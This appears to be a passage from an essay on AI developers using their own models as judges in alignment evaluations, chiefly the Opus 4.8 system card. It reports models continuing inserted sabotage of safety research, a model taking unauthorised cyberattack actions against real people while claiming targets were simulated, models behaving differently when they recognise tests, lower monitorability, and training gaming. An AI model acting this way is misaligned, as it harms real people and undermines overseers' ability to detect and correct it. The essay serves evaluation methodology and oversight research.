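The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used Opus 4.8 as a research agent in a simulated AI company. It found no case in which the model spontaneously sabotaged safety research. When the institute inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. These tests provide a separate source of evidence on one important kind of failure, using scenarios that Anthropic did not design. However, the institute tested an early version of the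 model, and the summary of its tests in the system card does not specify who or what scored the transcripts.

Andon Labs, another outside tester, reviewed Opus 4.8's conduct in a simulated retail business and found no clear instances of the misconduct seen in other recent models. Opus 4.7 had misbehaved in the same simulation, so the test can detect at least some failures.

The institute and Meridian Labs also ran Petri on 346 scenarios, with judges from three developers. Opus 4.8 scored best among publicly available models on nearly every measure. This result is not fully independent, because Opus 4.7 was one of the three judges and one of the two investigators. Scores from the GPT and Gemini judges alone, on the sessions that GPT-5.5 ran, would be a better check.

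Another weakness of most of these tests is that they use simulated situations. The institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, although suppressing unrelated activations also increased it by a smaller amount. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, using an unrelated judge won't correct for this, because that judge will be scoring the same behaviour.

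### Why developers use their own models

Developers have good practical reasons to use related judges. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the popularity of model judges in general to their performance, scalability and low cost compared with people. Several further advantages apply to a developer's own models:

- **Capability.** The developer may have a stronger model than it sells to the public. Mythos Preview was more capable than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic wants its investigators to improve along with the models they test.
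- **Confidentiality.** Some audit sessions contained Anthropic's internal code and records of real internal work. Using another company's hosted model would mean sending it that material.
- **Access to reasoning.** The audit measured whether the target's private reasoning matched its visible behaviour, so the judge had to read that reasoning.
- **Continuity.** Anthropic kept the version of the audit it had used for Mythos Preview, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare. A new judge would have to rescore the older models too.

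These advantages support using a related judge for most of the grading, but a developer can still check a sample with an unrelated one. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes such a check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded models on whether they responded even-handedly to requests from opposing political perspectives, and Anthropic then had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts.

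The graders disagreed most about Llama 4's responses. People who examined the disagreements found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response sounded neutral but did not engage with the request, or in which one side received a better-argued answer. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Claude's standard seems reasonable, but it could favour Claude if Claude's own answers tend to match each other in depth and structure. Human ratings of the disputed pairs would help settle which grader was closer to the intended standard.

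The check also illustrates a technical reason for a developer to use its own model as judge, which is access to the model's probabilities. Claude graded by the probability it gave to each possible verdict, but GPT-5's probabilities were not available, so Anthropic had to use its written verdicts. Anthropic therefore could not match the two graders' thresholds exactly, which may explain some of the disagreement. A sample of 250 also leaves a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a rate near 90%. Because of these two limits, the check could detect only a large difference between the graders.

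### Other reports from late 2026

OpenAI's reports raise a similar problem. OpenAI says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, or how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's failures and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it failed just as often. Comparing the models' failure rates therefore requires measuring what share of each model's failures the monitor catches.

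Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows the value of tests run outside the company. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the general-access model of the same generation, as very low. In August, the UK institute reported on a cybersecurity test in which it had given Mythos 5 internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk to low.

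The incident does not prove that a Claude judge had passed the same behaviour earlier, since the company's own tests may never have created that situation. In October, Anthropic published its investigation of the incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the institute published its own, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The institute's researchers found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people.

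Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring could become harder when models justify misconduct by reasoning that the situation is simulated. A judge that finds this reasoning plausible may excuse a real attack as harmless play in a test. They found similar behaviour in models from other providers, so a judge from another developer might accept the same excuse. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the target appears to think the situation is simulated.

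In Anthropic's newest reports, judges still interpret the evidence from activations. The card for Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator with interpretability tools and a judge that scores the findings from 1 to 10. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for giving little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

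Errors in these assessments can affect more than the system card that reports them. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of four arguments that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. If the judges missed such misalignment, that argument would be weaker than it appears.

### A checklist for readers

*LLJ Cards* proposes 45 questions for anyone reporting results from a model judge. Its five cards cover the purpose of the evaluation, its criteria, and how the evaluators developed, ran and validated the judge. For example, the report should give the judge's family, version and date of access, explain why the evaluators chose it, describe the prompt and show how they calculated the score. It should also include unaggregated results and disclose the limitations.

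The questions don't cover how the judge is related to the target or whether the judge helped train the target, so a report could answer all of them and still omit the information most relevant here. The following checklist adds those points and applies them to the Opus 4.8 card.

| What to look for | What the Opus 4.8 card provides |
|---|---|
| **Judge:** the exact model and version behind each score | Clear for the constitution test and training review, unclear for the audit |
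| **Role in training:** whether the judge or a relative wrote training data or supplied rewards | Training included data from other models, which the card does not name. It does not specify which models supplied rewards |
| **Context:** whether the judge saw the whole transcript, the target's instructions and reasoning, and any authorship cues | Definitions of the behaviours, but not the audit judge's full prompt |
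| **Results by judge:** separate scores for each target | Averages across the two investigators, with a general statement that they agreed |
| **Sensitivity:** measured on the target's own known failures | No figure for the audit |
| **Human sampling of passes:** a random sample of what the judge did not flag, and the number of failures found | Extensive human reading, but no estimate of the judge's misses |
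| **Outside check:** who ran it, on which version, for which failures, and who controlled the published text | UK AISI on an early version, plus tests by Meridian Labs and Andon Labs |

The most important items in a report are the judges' sensitivity and a human check of a sample of the outputs they passed. If a report has neither, its failure rate is best read as only the rate at which the judges flagged failures. Results broken down by judge are the next most useful item, since a reader can exclude judges related to the target model and see whether the conclusion changes.

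An outside organisation may have examined a different question from the developer's. For example, METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. It assessed how much the model could contribute to AI research, so its findings are not a check on the alignment audit. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

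An outside check on one release can also be missing from the next. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes the institute's testing again, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card section by section.

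### What the Opus 4.8 card establishes

The card gives good evidence that Opus 4.8 improved on some specific behaviours, because a few of the differences are too large for a modest judging bias to explain. In one evaluation, models summarised coding work that contained problems such as failing tests. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. If the two models really failed equally often and the judge raised no false alarms, it would have to have caught Opus 4.8's failures only 13% as often as Mythos Preview's. That is possible but unlikely, since the problems were in the transcripts for the judge to find.

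Some other results do not depend on a judge's opinion. In one test, models had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code, and each case had a definite answer. Opus 4.8 got every case right, while Opus 4.7, the next best model, was wrong 25% of the time. This is strong evidence about how carefully the models investigate small programs, but weak evidence about whether a judge can recognise deception in a long conversation.

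The evidence is weaker for small differences between models and for absolute failure rates. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.8 pursued dangerous goals across different situations. Suppose that 2,600 independent sessions contained no flagged case of some behaviour. With a perfect judge, the true rate in those scenarios would be below about 0.12% at 95% confidence. If the judge caught only half of the cases, the limit would be 0.23%, and if it caught 10%, the limit would be 1.2%. The card doesn't report what share of cases the audit's judge catches, so a reader cannot tell which limit applies. The real limits would also be higher because pairs of sessions shared a scenario and so were not fully independent.

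The card provides the least evidence on whether Opus 4.8 games its training, meaning that it behaves well in training to get the reward. Mythos Preview pointed out in its review of the draft that no evaluation tested specifically for this, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable. A related model can therefore find real gaps in a report. But Mythos Preview was comparing the draft with Anthropic's internal discussions, so it could not be expected to find a failure that nobody at the company had noticed.
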